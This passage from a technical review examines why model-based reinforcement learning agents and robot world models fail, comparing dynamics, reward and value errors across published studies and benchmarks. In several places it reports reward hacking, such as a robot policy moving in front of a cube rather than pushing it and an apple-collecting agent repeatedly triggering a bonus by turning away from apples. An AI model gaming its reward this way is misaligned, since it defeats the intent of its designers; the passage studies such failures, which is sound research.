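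In separate tests on brick sorting, Yang and colleagues varied the share of recorded data in the mixture. The robot completed the task in 5 per cent of attempts when the share was 0.1, 50 per cent when it was 0.6, and 30 per cent when it was 0.9. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score at 0.1 to the policy forgetting what it had learned, though the score is also consistent with the idea that real data limit how far a policy can exploit the model's errors. They suggest that at 0.9 the policy stayed too close to the recorded behaviour to discover anything better. They also acknowledge that their model still predicts physically impossible events in rare situations, and propose adding estimates of uncertainty.

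Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed exploitation directly in *World-VLA-Loop*. Existing video models often showed a robot succeeding when its actions were slightly off and should have missed the object. The researchers therefore trained their model on near misses as well as successes, and had it predict the reward along with the video. On two simulated tasks and a real one, the outcome in the generated video matched the true outcome in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with 54 to 66 per cent when they left out the near misses.

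They then trained a VLA inside the model, ran the improved policy on the real robot and used the results to retrain the model. For the second round, they started again from the original policy and trained it in the updated model. The success rates on the real robot were:

| Task | Original policy | After first round | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
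| Pushing a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

With 30 attempts per test, the first round added seven successes on the cup task and four on the cube task. The second round's gains suggest that retraining made the model more useful, because the policy had not kept its earlier improvements. But Liu and colleagues did not report what happens if the original policy trains for longer in the first model.

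On six tasks in the LIBERO simulator, training inside the world model raised the average success rate from 83 to 96 per cent. Training in the simulator itself reached about 99 per cent, averaged over a larger set of tasks, so errors in the model seem to have lowered the success rate only slightly.

In the cube task, the policy also learned in the first round to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, which Liu and colleagues describe as reward hacking. After they retrained the model on the robot's real attempts, the next policy was more precise. They attribute the failure to the model's inaccuracy on fine spatial detail, but a reward predictor that wrongly scored the movement as a success could have caused the same behavior.

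## Which part fails first: the dynamics, the reward or the value estimate?

Model-based agents chain several learned functions, and a mistake in any of them can lead to the same bad action, such as moving in front of a cube instead of pushing it. TD-MPC2 has five such functions, which Hansen and colleagues train on different targets:

| Component | Output | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Latent state | None of its own; it learns through the three losses below |
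| Dynamics | Next latent state | Encoding of the actual next observation |
| Reward | Immediate reward | Recorded reward |
| Value | Return after an action | Recorded reward plus a discounted value estimate for the next state |
| Policy | Action | Whatever action the value function rates highly |

Researchers can check the reward function directly against recorded rewards, but they can't check the value function this way because its targets contain its own estimates. The value function's errors then carry over to the policy.

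### Four faults on the grid

Suppose the grid robot is two cells south of the dock and plans one step ahead. It scores each action by the predicted reward plus 0.9 times the value of the predicted next cell. If every component is correct, a step north scores highest, at 0.9. In each row below, one component is wrong and the others are correct.

| Faulty component | Mistake | Chosen step (score) | Result |
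|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Places the robot two cells west of the dock | East (0.9) | The robot hits the edge |
| Dynamics | Swaps the effects of north and east | East (0.9) | The robot hits the edge |
| Reward | Predicts a reward of 1 for going west | West (1.73) | The robot reaches the predicted cell but gets no reward |
| Value | Rates the southeast corner at 2 instead of 0.81 | South (1.8) | The cell and the reward are as predicted, but the expected return never comes |

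With the value fault, the robot stays in the corner, because bumping into the edge there also scores 1.8. Telling the encoder fault from the dynamics fault requires comparing the latent state with the robot's true position. *AnyGoal* separated these two sources of error by giving some of its models the true positions.

### Rewards for impossible images

A flawed dynamics model can also produce states for which no correct reward exists. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies this in Shooter, the game with a spaceship and three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot, and earns 20 for hitting a bullseye or 10 for hitting another part of a target. The shape of the explosion shows which one it hit.

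Suppose the model predicts each pixel from a patch of the previous image that is too small to show both the top of a target and the bullet below it. When the bullet hits, the model predicts part of the explosion wrongly, producing an image that never occurs in the game. A reward function that detects correct explosions is right on every real screen, but it gives this image 0. Ignoring the discount, the planner then values a perfect shot at −1 instead of 19, so it doesn't fire.

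Talvitie derives an error bound for this situation. Let s_t be the state of the game and z_t the state of the model after the same actions from the same start. The average error in the value of the planner's rollout policy over T steps is at most

Σ_{t=1}^{T} γ^{t−1} E |R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|

where R is the true reward function and R̂ the learned one. This holds because the two rollouts share their actions, so their returns differ only by the discounted differences between their rewards. If R̂ gives the garbled explosion 20 points, the faulty image adds nothing to the error. The usual bounds instead add a dynamics term that charges the maximum reward error for every wrong state, and Talvitie proves that the new bound is never larger than these.

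The proof assumes a deterministic environment and a rollout policy that ignores the current state, such as one that acts at random. Since the bound has no separate term for the dynamics, a model could in principle satisfy it with states that look nothing like the game's. Talvitie takes this to support training models only to predict rewards, though he cautions that reward sequences may be much harder to learn than state sequences when rewards are rare.

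His remedy extends hallucinated replay to the reward function, which learns to predict the game's reward from the model's state. He compared this reward function with one learned from real screens and with a hand-written one that was correct on every real screen. The planner estimated each action's value from 50 random rollouts of 20 steps.

With the small patch, ordinary training of the dynamics failed. Hallucinated replay made the model's rollouts more stable, but the agent still failed with the hand-written reward function and did poorly with the one learned from real screens. With a reward function trained on the model's own states, the agent performed about as well as a planner with a perfect model. The learned functions also beat the hand-written one when the bullseyes moved, a motion the model could not predict. The function learned from real screens was never trained on garbled images,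 so its advantage there came from lucky generalization.

These results suggest that a planner given the correct reward function for a new task may still fail if its model generates states the function was not designed for. A reward function trained to compensate for one model's mistakes may also need retraining when the model changes.

### Failures in an apple-collecting agent

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also trained a reward function on a model's predictions, but with human ratings. The agent collected apples in a simulated arena. Two apples were in the open, and a third was behind a gate that a button opened. In some versions, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

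Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to collect data for a video model, and another 10 hours rating videos the model generated. The agent sampled 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, then planned again. In versions of the arena with an edge, it ate an average of two of the three apples, while an agent acting randomly averaged one. A model-free agent ate all three but fell off more than 900 times during training.

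The agent had no value function, so the remaining failures came from the video model or the reward. Rahtz and colleagues used two methods to find out which:

- They started the video model from a real situation in which the agent had failed, steered it with a keyboard, and watched the predicted reward. This could show, for example, whether the reward failed to rise near an apple or the image fell apart on the way there.
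- They examined the plans the agent had rejected. In one case, the agent turned away from a visible apple. One of its rejected plans did go to the apple, but the reward function had not responded to it.

The dynamics failures included apples that appeared and disappeared and long rollouts that degraded into a jumble of colours. The reward function occasionally did not respond to an apple in plain view. More often, the predicted reward fluctuated or did not rise steadily as the agent approached an apple.

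Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of the reward failures also came from the video model. The reward fluctuated when the apples shimmered, and contractors had to judge distances in blurry videos. A fault in one component can therefore cause failures in another. Rahtz and colleagues do not report how often each type of failure occurred.

A hand-written bonus also caused trouble. The agent received 100 points when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, a pattern meant to show that it had eaten an apple. Sometimes the agent instead collected the bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. More accurate learned functions would not have fixed this, because the rule itself was wrong.

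### Values at the edge of a rollout

A perfect dynamics model can also expose a fault in the value function. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics in offline methods such as MOPO and MOReL, which combine uncertainty penalties with short rollouts from recorded states. In many cases the methods then failed, whereas they should have improved if model error were their only problem.

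Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells, the dataset contains cells 1 to 3, and each rollout lasts two steps. A rollout from cell 3 can reach cell 4 and then cell 5, where it stops. Each update adjusts the value of one cell using the value of the next. Cell 5 appears only as the next cell, so the agent uses its value but never updates it. If every reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the initial guess for cell 5 is 10, cell 4 gets a value of 9 and cell 3 a value of 8.1. Running more two-step rollouts does not correct this. With a neural network, the error can also grow, because raising the value of cell 4 may raise that of cell 5 too.

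Sims and colleagues call a state "edge-of-reach" if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. The policy then makes the overestimation worse by choosing actions that lead to whichever of these states has the most inflated value.

The same failure occurred in a simple environment where the state is a point on a plane and each action moves it by a chosen amount. Rollouts started in a central square and lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The agent was trained on the true dynamics and improved at first, but its value estimates later grew without limit. Its final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states eliminated the problem, although this affected only 0.4 per cent of the states used in training.

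To remedy this in practice, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate for the next state. The estimates vary most for states the functions were never trained on, so edge-of-reach states get low values. The table compares RAVL with MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes model uncertainty, on a standard set of simulated robots. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance.

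| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
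| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics in place of a learned model, MOBILE's score collapsed on five of the nine datasets and barely changed on two of the Halfcheetah datasets. The true dynamics have no uncertainty, so MOBILE's penalty fell to zero, as any similar method's would. Sims and colleagues conclude that these penalties had been accidentally suppressing edge-of-reach values. MOPO's penalty does tend to be larger where RAVL's value functions differ more, but the correlations are moderate, between 0.27 and 0.49.

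The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence. Without a penalty, value estimates in a learned model exceeded 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so overpredicted rewards can't explain the value estimates.

The swap replaced the learned model with perfect dynamics but kept the rollouts short. An engineer with perfect dynamics could instead run full episodes, which would be ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator. The finding matters more when models improve but their users don't change the rollout length. Sims and colleagues also note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so value errors dominate there. In tests with camera images, they found that RAVL worked better with an uncertainty penalty than without one, which suggests that model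 error matters more when the dynamics are harder to learn.

### When the plan ends after three steps

TD-MPC2 also relies on a value estimate at the end of a short rollout, but it uses this estimate every time it acts. It scores a plan of H steps by

Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} γ^h R(z_h, a_h) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H)

where Q is the learned value function. If an agent earns 1 point per step forever, γ is 0.99 and H is 3, the predicted rewards contribute about 3 points to the score and the value estimate contributes 97.

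*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high by 15 per cent for a one-legged robot with four action dimensions and by 231 per cent for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, they were too high by 746 per cent in a sliding task and by 2,159 per cent in running. Percentages can exaggerate the error when the true return is small, but an estimate more than 22 times the true value is still a serious failure.

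Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The planner chooses the actions that go into the replay buffer, but the value function learns to evaluate the policy. When the policy favours an action the planner rarely takes, the buffer has little data to correct an inflated estimate of that action's value.

Planning can hide an error in the value estimate and keep it from being corrected. Suppose a greedy agent overrates a dead end. It goes there, finds nothing, and lowers its estimate. An agent that looks ahead may see a better reward elsewhere and never visit the dead end, so its estimate stays wrong. If it later starts nearer the dead end, with the better reward beyond its planning horizon, the same estimate can mislead it.

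Lin and colleagues also derive a bound that separates the sources of error. In the long run, the planner's loss relative to the best policy is at most

(2 / (1 − γ^H)) [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H (1 + γ²) ε_v / (1 − γ)² ]

where ε_p is the loss from imperfect search, ε_v is the largest error in the policy's estimated value, and C is the contribution of model error. If γ is 0.99, H is 3, the largest reward is 1 and the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, C is about 2.9. A value error of 1 point contributes about 19,200.

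This does not show that value errors matter thousands of times more. The theorem they build on measures the value function's error against the best policy's value instead of the current policy's. Under that definition, a 1-point error adds only 0.97 points to the bound, less than the model's error does. In this example, both bounds also exceed 100 points, the largest possible loss. Only experiments can show which error dominates.

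Their remedy, TD-M(PC)², trains the policy to maximize

E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) + β log μ(a | s) ]

The α term encourages varied actions. The new β term, in which μ is the planner's action distribution, keeps the policy close to actions in the buffer. Adding this term reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks. A policy that only imitated the planner did almost as well in the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it. They did not redesign the dynamics model, so the value function was probably the bottleneck, although a better policy also collects different data for the model.

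Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, made three further changes to produce an agent called PL-MPC. Its value function learns from up to three recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, its planner lowers the final value when several value functions disagree, and its policy gives more weight to actions from successful episodes. The dynamics model and the search procedure are those of TD-M(PC)². These are some of the average returns on the humanoid tasks, with standard deviations across runs:

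| Task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 ± 122 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Slide | 210 ± 39 | 902 ± 24 | 910 ± 7 |
| Sit, hard version | 744 ± 165 | 821 ± 64 | 635 ± 233 |
| Hurdle | 86 ± 26 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Balance, hard version | 102 ± 17 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |

PL-MPC had a higher average than TD-M(PC)² on eight of the 13 tasks and a lower average on the other five. The gains on hurdle and balance suggest that value learning was still limiting the agent on those tasks, but the results varied widely between runs. The three changes affect both the value function and the policy, so the averages don't isolate the effect of the value estimate.

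### Swapping components one at a time

Which component fails first depends on the setting. Value errors are the main problem in the offline benchmarks, where the learned models are accurate and the rollouts are short. The same is probably true of TD-MPC2's hardest humanoid tasks. In the apple arena, the video model seems to have caused most of the problems. In Shooter, the learned dynamics were flawed, but the flaw did almost no harm when the reward function was suitable. Outdated reward and value estimates caused several of the failures that Wan and colleagues found after a local change in reward.

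Most of this evidence comes from familiar tasks. The closest test of unfamiliar situations is the Minipacman experiment by Hamrick and colleagues, where even using the true simulator did not make up for value and policy networks trained on other mazes.

A more systematic test would replace each component in turn with a correct version:

- **State:** train a second agent on true positions instead of images.
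- **Dynamics:** run each candidate plan in the simulator and encode the resulting images.
- **Reward:** run the simulator alongside the model and use its rewards for the same actions.
- **Value:** run the policy many times in the simulator from the end of each plan and average the returns.

Replacing a component with a perfect one can make an agent worse, because the other components may have adapted to the old one's errors. This happened when Talvitie used a correct reward function with a flawed model, and when Sims and colleagues used correct dynamics with short rollouts. A drop in performance after a replacement therefore doesn't show that the original component was accurate.

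Replacing one learned component at a time with its true counterpart can also miss a fault whose effect is hidden by another fault. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, in 42 per cent with true dynamics, in 60 per cent with true values, and in 90 per cent with both. Correcting the dynamics adds only 2 points on its own, but 30 points once the values are right. Testing every combination of learned and true versions of four components takes 16 versions of the agent.

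What the test measures also depends on when the simulator replaces the learned model. If the swap happens only at test time, the agent keeps the values it learned from the old model, so the test measures how much the dynamics model harms the final decisions. Using the simulator throughout training also changes what the value function and policy learn. Boyalakuntla and colleagues cite an experiment that did this, in which Palenicek and colleagues used perfect dynamics to add more predicted rewards to the value function's training targets. Each additional step still helped less than the one before, and a version that used recorded rewards instead of a model did about as well.

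## How can one tell whether a world model is good enough to act on?

Replacing components one at a time requires a simulator and many versions of the agent. Researchers more often judge a world model by its prediction error on held-out data, which is much easier to measure. But this error is a poor guide to how well an agent will act. On the Push-T task, Maes and colleagues found that the prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. In *AnyGoal*, some models predicted more accurately on a new task but planned worse.

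### Two models of the same grid

Suppose the grid robot can use either of two models. The first wrongly predicts that every step west or south leaves the robot where it is, which makes 18 of its 56 entries wrong. But the robot can reach the dock from any cell by going only north and east, so a planner using this model always finds a shortest route.

The second model has one wrong entry, which predicts that a step north from the cell east of the start takes the robot through the wall to the cell beyond. This false shortcut reduces the predicted route from six steps to five, so the planner sends the robot east and then north into the wall. The robot stays where it is, makes the same plan again and never reaches the dock. The second model therefore earns no return despite predicting 98 per cent of steps correctly, while the first earns the best possible return with 68 per cent correct.

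*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. Training usually maximizes the likelihood of the recorded next states, Σ log p(s′ | s, a), whereas the planner maximizes reward. The training objective does not reflect which transitions matter for maximizing reward.

In tests of 1,000 models of Cartpole and 2,400 of a simulated cheetah, controllers tended to earn more reward when their models assigned higher likelihood to an expert's trajectories. There was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole state space. A good controller never visits most of that space, so a model's accuracy there is a poor predictor of the controller's reward.

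In a more direct test, Lambert and colleagues took a Cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. A model's likelihood can therefore improve while the model becomes much worse for control, although ordinary training doesn't search for such changes. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research often found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the agent's actions.

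The mismatch is more serious when the environment changes. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), an agent with a single task can tolerate a model that fits only its current behaviour. After a change, the agent needs the model to be accurate for whatever it does next.

### Weighting errors by their effect on value

One response is to train the model to be most accurate where errors would change the agent's value estimates. The direct method penalizes the difference between the value of the predicted state and the value of the real one. With neural networks, however, the model can minimize this loss by predicting an impossible state that happens to have the right value. The value function was never trained on such states, so its estimates for them are arbitrary and may change at the next update.

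Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a loss called VaGraM, which uses only the slope of the value function V at the real next state s′:

L = Σ_i Σ_d (∂V/∂s_d)² (ŝ_{i,d} − s′_{i,d})²

Here i indexes the recorded transitions, d indexes the dimensions of the state, and ŝ is the predicted next state. Suppose a hopping robot's value changes by 10 for each metre of height but by only 0.1 for each metre of forward position. An error of 1 centimetre in height then changes the value as much as an error of 1 metre in position. The loss squares each dimension's error separately, so errors in different dimensions can't cancel.

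Voelcker and colleagues put this loss into MBPO, the agent that uses short branched rollouts, and tested it on Hopper. With the usual network, the loss made no difference. With a much smaller network, the ordinary model could not keep the robot upright, while the VaGraM model performed almost as well as before. They also added irrelevant variables with complicated dynamics to the observations. With five of these, both versions did well. With 15, VaGraM did much better, and with 20, neither could reliably stabilize the robot.

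These tests all kept the same reward, and the weights come from the value function for that reward. The two grid models show what could go wrong if the reward changes. A loss based only on value would rank the first model higher, since its 18 errors never affect the route to the dock. But if the reward moves to the southeast corner, that model gives no route from ten of the 13 other cells where the robot can act, because all ten routes require a step south. The second model now gives perfect plans from every cell, since its one false shortcut leads the wrong way.

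The performance a real agent would lose in transfer probably depends on the size of its model. In a simple pendulum task, a sufficiently flexible network reached nearly the same solution with VaGraM as with the ordinary loss function. The drop in performance should be greatest when a small model has to give up some accuracy, or when the old reward didn't depend on a variable.

### Looking past the next step

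Another response is to train the model as usual but test it more thoroughly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an example of how little next-step accuracy can show about whether a model tracks the state of a game. In a variant of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes legal predictions in more than 99 per cent of states.

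A classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, explains what a better test must do. Two different states always differ in which future sequences they allow, but the shortest sequence that reveals the difference may be long. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations in two ways:

- **Compression:** if two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
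- **Distinction:** if two histories lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that are possible from one state but not from the other, and only after the right history.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers' predicted next turns were almost always legal, and their routes were usually the shortest, but they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the predictions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Route planning also failed when the researchers forced detours. The transformers could follow familiar kinds of route but had not learned a consistent map from which to work out new ones. Language models trained on Othello and logic puzzles showed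 similar inconsistencies.

These transformers predict the next turn in a route, so they are closer to policies with an implicit map than to the explicit models a planner uses. The tests also need a finite set of states and deterministic rules that the researchers already know. For continuous physics, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes an inductive-bias probe, which examines how a trained model extrapolates from new data. The researchers repeatedly fit the model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed set of laws, then compare the functions it learns with functions that obey those laws. For instance, a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should tend to make Newtonian predictions when fitted to new data. Maes and colleagues cite analyses in which sequence models fitted physical trajectories accurately without recovering the local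 laws behind them, the kind of failure this probe should detect.

AutumnBench, which applies a method called WorldTest, instead tests what an agent has learned from exploring a text-based grid world that it can only partly observe. After exploring, the agent has to fill in missing frames, detect a change in the environment and plan. These tasks measure only behaviour, so they can compare agents with very different internal models, or with none. It also means that a wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent learned the wrong dynamics or failed to use what it knew.

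### Five frozen models of Pong

Even a strong agent's world model can be of little use for training another policy. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced DreamerV3 and four other agents that train their policies in imagination. They then froze each agent's final world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it using the agent's own method, and tested that policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

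| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run of the agent, but the pattern is consistent. When Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the games.

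To see what was wrong, they ran an independently trained policy inside the frozen models. Balls and paddles disappeared, balls changed direction for no reason, and in STORM the paddle did not respond properly to actions. The same models had produced convincing games with the agents' original policies. He et al. found a similar dependence on the policy in MuZero, whose model was most accurate for the policy it had trained with.

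Lu and colleagues suggest that during normal training, the model only needs to generate useful variations on recent experience, because new data keep correcting it. If so, freezing the model earlier while the policy continues to learn should reduce the agent's performance. Earlier freezing reduced performance for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, and slightly for TWISTER, but not for Simulus. The results for STORM were irregular. Model exploitation is another likely cause of these declines, since a policy trained in a frozen model can keep exploiting the same error without new data to correct it.

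The researchers also added a reconstruction loss for the part of the image containing the ball. They trained new models on a fixed set of recorded games, with and without this loss, and then trained identical policies on the images the models generated. The extra loss raised the average score by 6 to 12 points for four models but did not help STORM. The best average was still only −1.0. Lu and colleagues chose the strength of the loss by comparing scores on this same test, so the gains may be slightly overestimated. Like VaGraM, the method focuses the model's training on what matters for the task, but a person has to decide what that is.

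### The right success rate for the wrong reasons

Researchers also use world models to test robot policies before running them on real hardware. They usually check whether policies that succeed more often in the model also succeed more often in reality. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether policies also fail in the same way in the model as in reality.

Their main experiment used seven world models, 20 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator and five policies. Each policy made 50 attempts at each task in the simulator and corresponding attempts inside each world model. Experts labelled every failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one, and recorded the stage at which the attempt failed. As a baseline, the researchers ran the simulator again from the same starting scenes.

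| Tested against the simulator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures at each stage | Average error in frequency of failure types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, second run | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 points |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 points |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 points |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 points |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 points |
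| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 points |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 points |

DW05 reproduced the differences in success rates moderately well but gave almost no information about where different policies failed. The other models mostly failed on both measures, so most of the evidence that a model can reproduce these differences without showing where policies fail comes from DW05. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of simulator attempts and while placing it in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve placement when the main problem was grasping.

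The benchmark also tests whether a model can predict when a small change to the scene will make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the rates again with new random seeds. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced success from 100 per cent to zero. Four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

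Across all pairs and models, 95 per cent of the predicted changes were too small. Because the researchers chose pairs with large real changes, even a model whose success rates varied at random would usually underestimate the changes, so errors in direction are more informative. The best model for each type of change got the direction right in 69 per cent of cases for position, 59 per cent for orientation and 76 per cent for size, compared with at least 95 per cent for the second simulator run.

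### Measuring decisions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, propose choosing the test according to what the model is for. They arrange the evidence on a scale from L0 to L7. Levels L0 to L3 cover visual realism, similarity to recorded futures, agreement with the instruction, and physical plausibility. Levels L4 to L7 cover response to actions, accuracy of rewards and values, ranking of policies, and improvement in real decisions.

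The important step is from L3 to L4, because a model that ignores the agent's actions can still do well on the first four levels. To test this step directly, one can reset the environment to the same state, try different actions, and check whether the model predicts how the results differ. Recorded data can replace this test only if they cover those actions and include everything that influenced the choice between them. Videos of humans are especially problematic because they contain no recorded robot actions, so another model has to infer them.

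At the highest level, Yu and colleagues recommend two measurements. Let π̂ be a policy optimized inside the model, π₀ a baseline policy, J the real return and Ĵ the return predicted by the model:

Lift = J(π̂) − J(π₀)

Exploitability gap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

Lift measures the benefit of using the model, and the gap measures how much the model overrates the policy trained in it. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment provides the numbers needed to calculate both, with random play as the baseline:

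| Temperature | Exploitability gap | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,893 | −17 |
| 0.50 | 1,864 | −14 |
| 1.00 | 277 | 658 |
| 1.15 | −174 | 882 |
| 1.30 | −21 | 543 |

The gap between predicted and actual scores is enough to identify the two models from which the controller learned nothing useful. But the temperature with the smallest gap did not produce the best policy, so accurately predicting the final score is not enough either.

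Yu and colleagues surveyed about 40 papers on world models for control, policy testing and synthetic data. The papers most often measured how closely predictions matched recorded futures and whether the final task succeeded. Only about a dozen tested whether the model ranked policies correctly, and almost none reported an exploitability gap. These counts rely on the metrics Yu and colleagues recorded for each paper, and they did not fully audit the appendices.

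One reason to test decision-making models on decisions is that easier measures can rank them wrongly. In the WorldArena benchmark, the models with the best video were not the most useful, and in RoboWM-Bench, video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the actions shown. A single score could hide such failures, so one proposal is to report the levels of evaluation separately. If a leaderboard needs one number, a model should first have to meet minimum standards for its response to actions, its predicted outcomes and its ranking of policies.

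The full protocol is expensive on physical robots. The minimum version is to try a few different actions from matched starting positions, compare three to five policies of clearly different strength, and carry out some of the plans the model rates highest. This last test can reveal plans that exploit errors in the model, but a few attempts can't show how common such plans are.

### What each measurement supports

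| Measurement | Claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | The model generates realistic video | Whether the video changes correctly with the action |
| Response to actions | The model can distinguish the results of the actions tested | Whether it stays accurate over long rollouts and predicts the right reward |
| Ranking of policies | The model can help choose between policies like those tested | Why they fail, and whether the model would overrate a policy optimized inside it |
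| Gain in real control | The whole system improves decisions on the tasks tested | Which component is responsible |

To attribute a gain in control to the world model, researchers need to compare the agent with a model-free agent that has a similar network and the same data, as Anand and colleagues did on Procgen. To claim generalization, they also need measurements under the changed conditions. Of the seven models in WorldFailBench, DW05 reproduced success rates best, but when objects changed size, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 29 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any model.

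## Do larger models and broader data solve the problem?

Most of the failures above come from fairly small models trained on one task, often on the behaviour of a single agent. Language models improved greatly as developers added parameters and text, so world models might improve in the same way. But adding data does not always make it broader. On the four-by-four grid, a model learns nothing about going north from a thousand more recordings of an expert that always starts by going east.

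### Scaling laws for world models

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, measured how prediction improves with more parameters, data and computation. Their main dataset contains 8.6 years of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a multiplayer combat game with seven maps. A fixed network called a tokenizer turns each image into 256 or 540 discrete codes, or tokens. A transformer then learns to predict the tokens of the next image from earlier images and the players' actions. For comparison, the researchers trained transformers to imitate the players by predicting their next actions.

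Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For each budget C, some choice of N and D gives the lowest loss, and these best values follow power laws:

N_best ∝ C^a  and  D_best ∝ C^b

L_best = c₀ C^(−c) + E

Here L is the prediction loss, E is the part that no amount of computation removes, and c₀ and c are fitted constants. The exponents a and b add to about 1, because C is proportional to N times D.

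| Prediction target | Input for each image | a (parameters) | b (data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Next action | 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Next action | One continuous code | 0.66 | 0.34 |

With 256 tokens per image, the best use of 100 times more computation is about 10 times more parameters and 10 times more data, much as in language models. With 540 tokens, it is about 17 times more parameters and only 5.5 times more data. Using more tokens compresses the image less, which should make each token easier to predict. Easier predictions require both a smaller model and fewer examples, and Pearce and colleagues could not say in advance which requirement would shrink faster. They found the same trend in recordings of a robot arm and in text. In text, the best number of parameters grew in proportion to computation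 raised to the power a, where a was 0.66 for single characters and 0.44 for longer chunks.

The exponents are uncertain because they depend on how the curves are fitted. A second fitting method gave 0.78 instead of 0.62 for image prediction with 540 tokens, and 0.47 instead of 0.66 for the last row. Still, when the researchers trained a model of 894 million parameters with ten times more computation than they had used to fit the laws, the result agreed well with their predictions.

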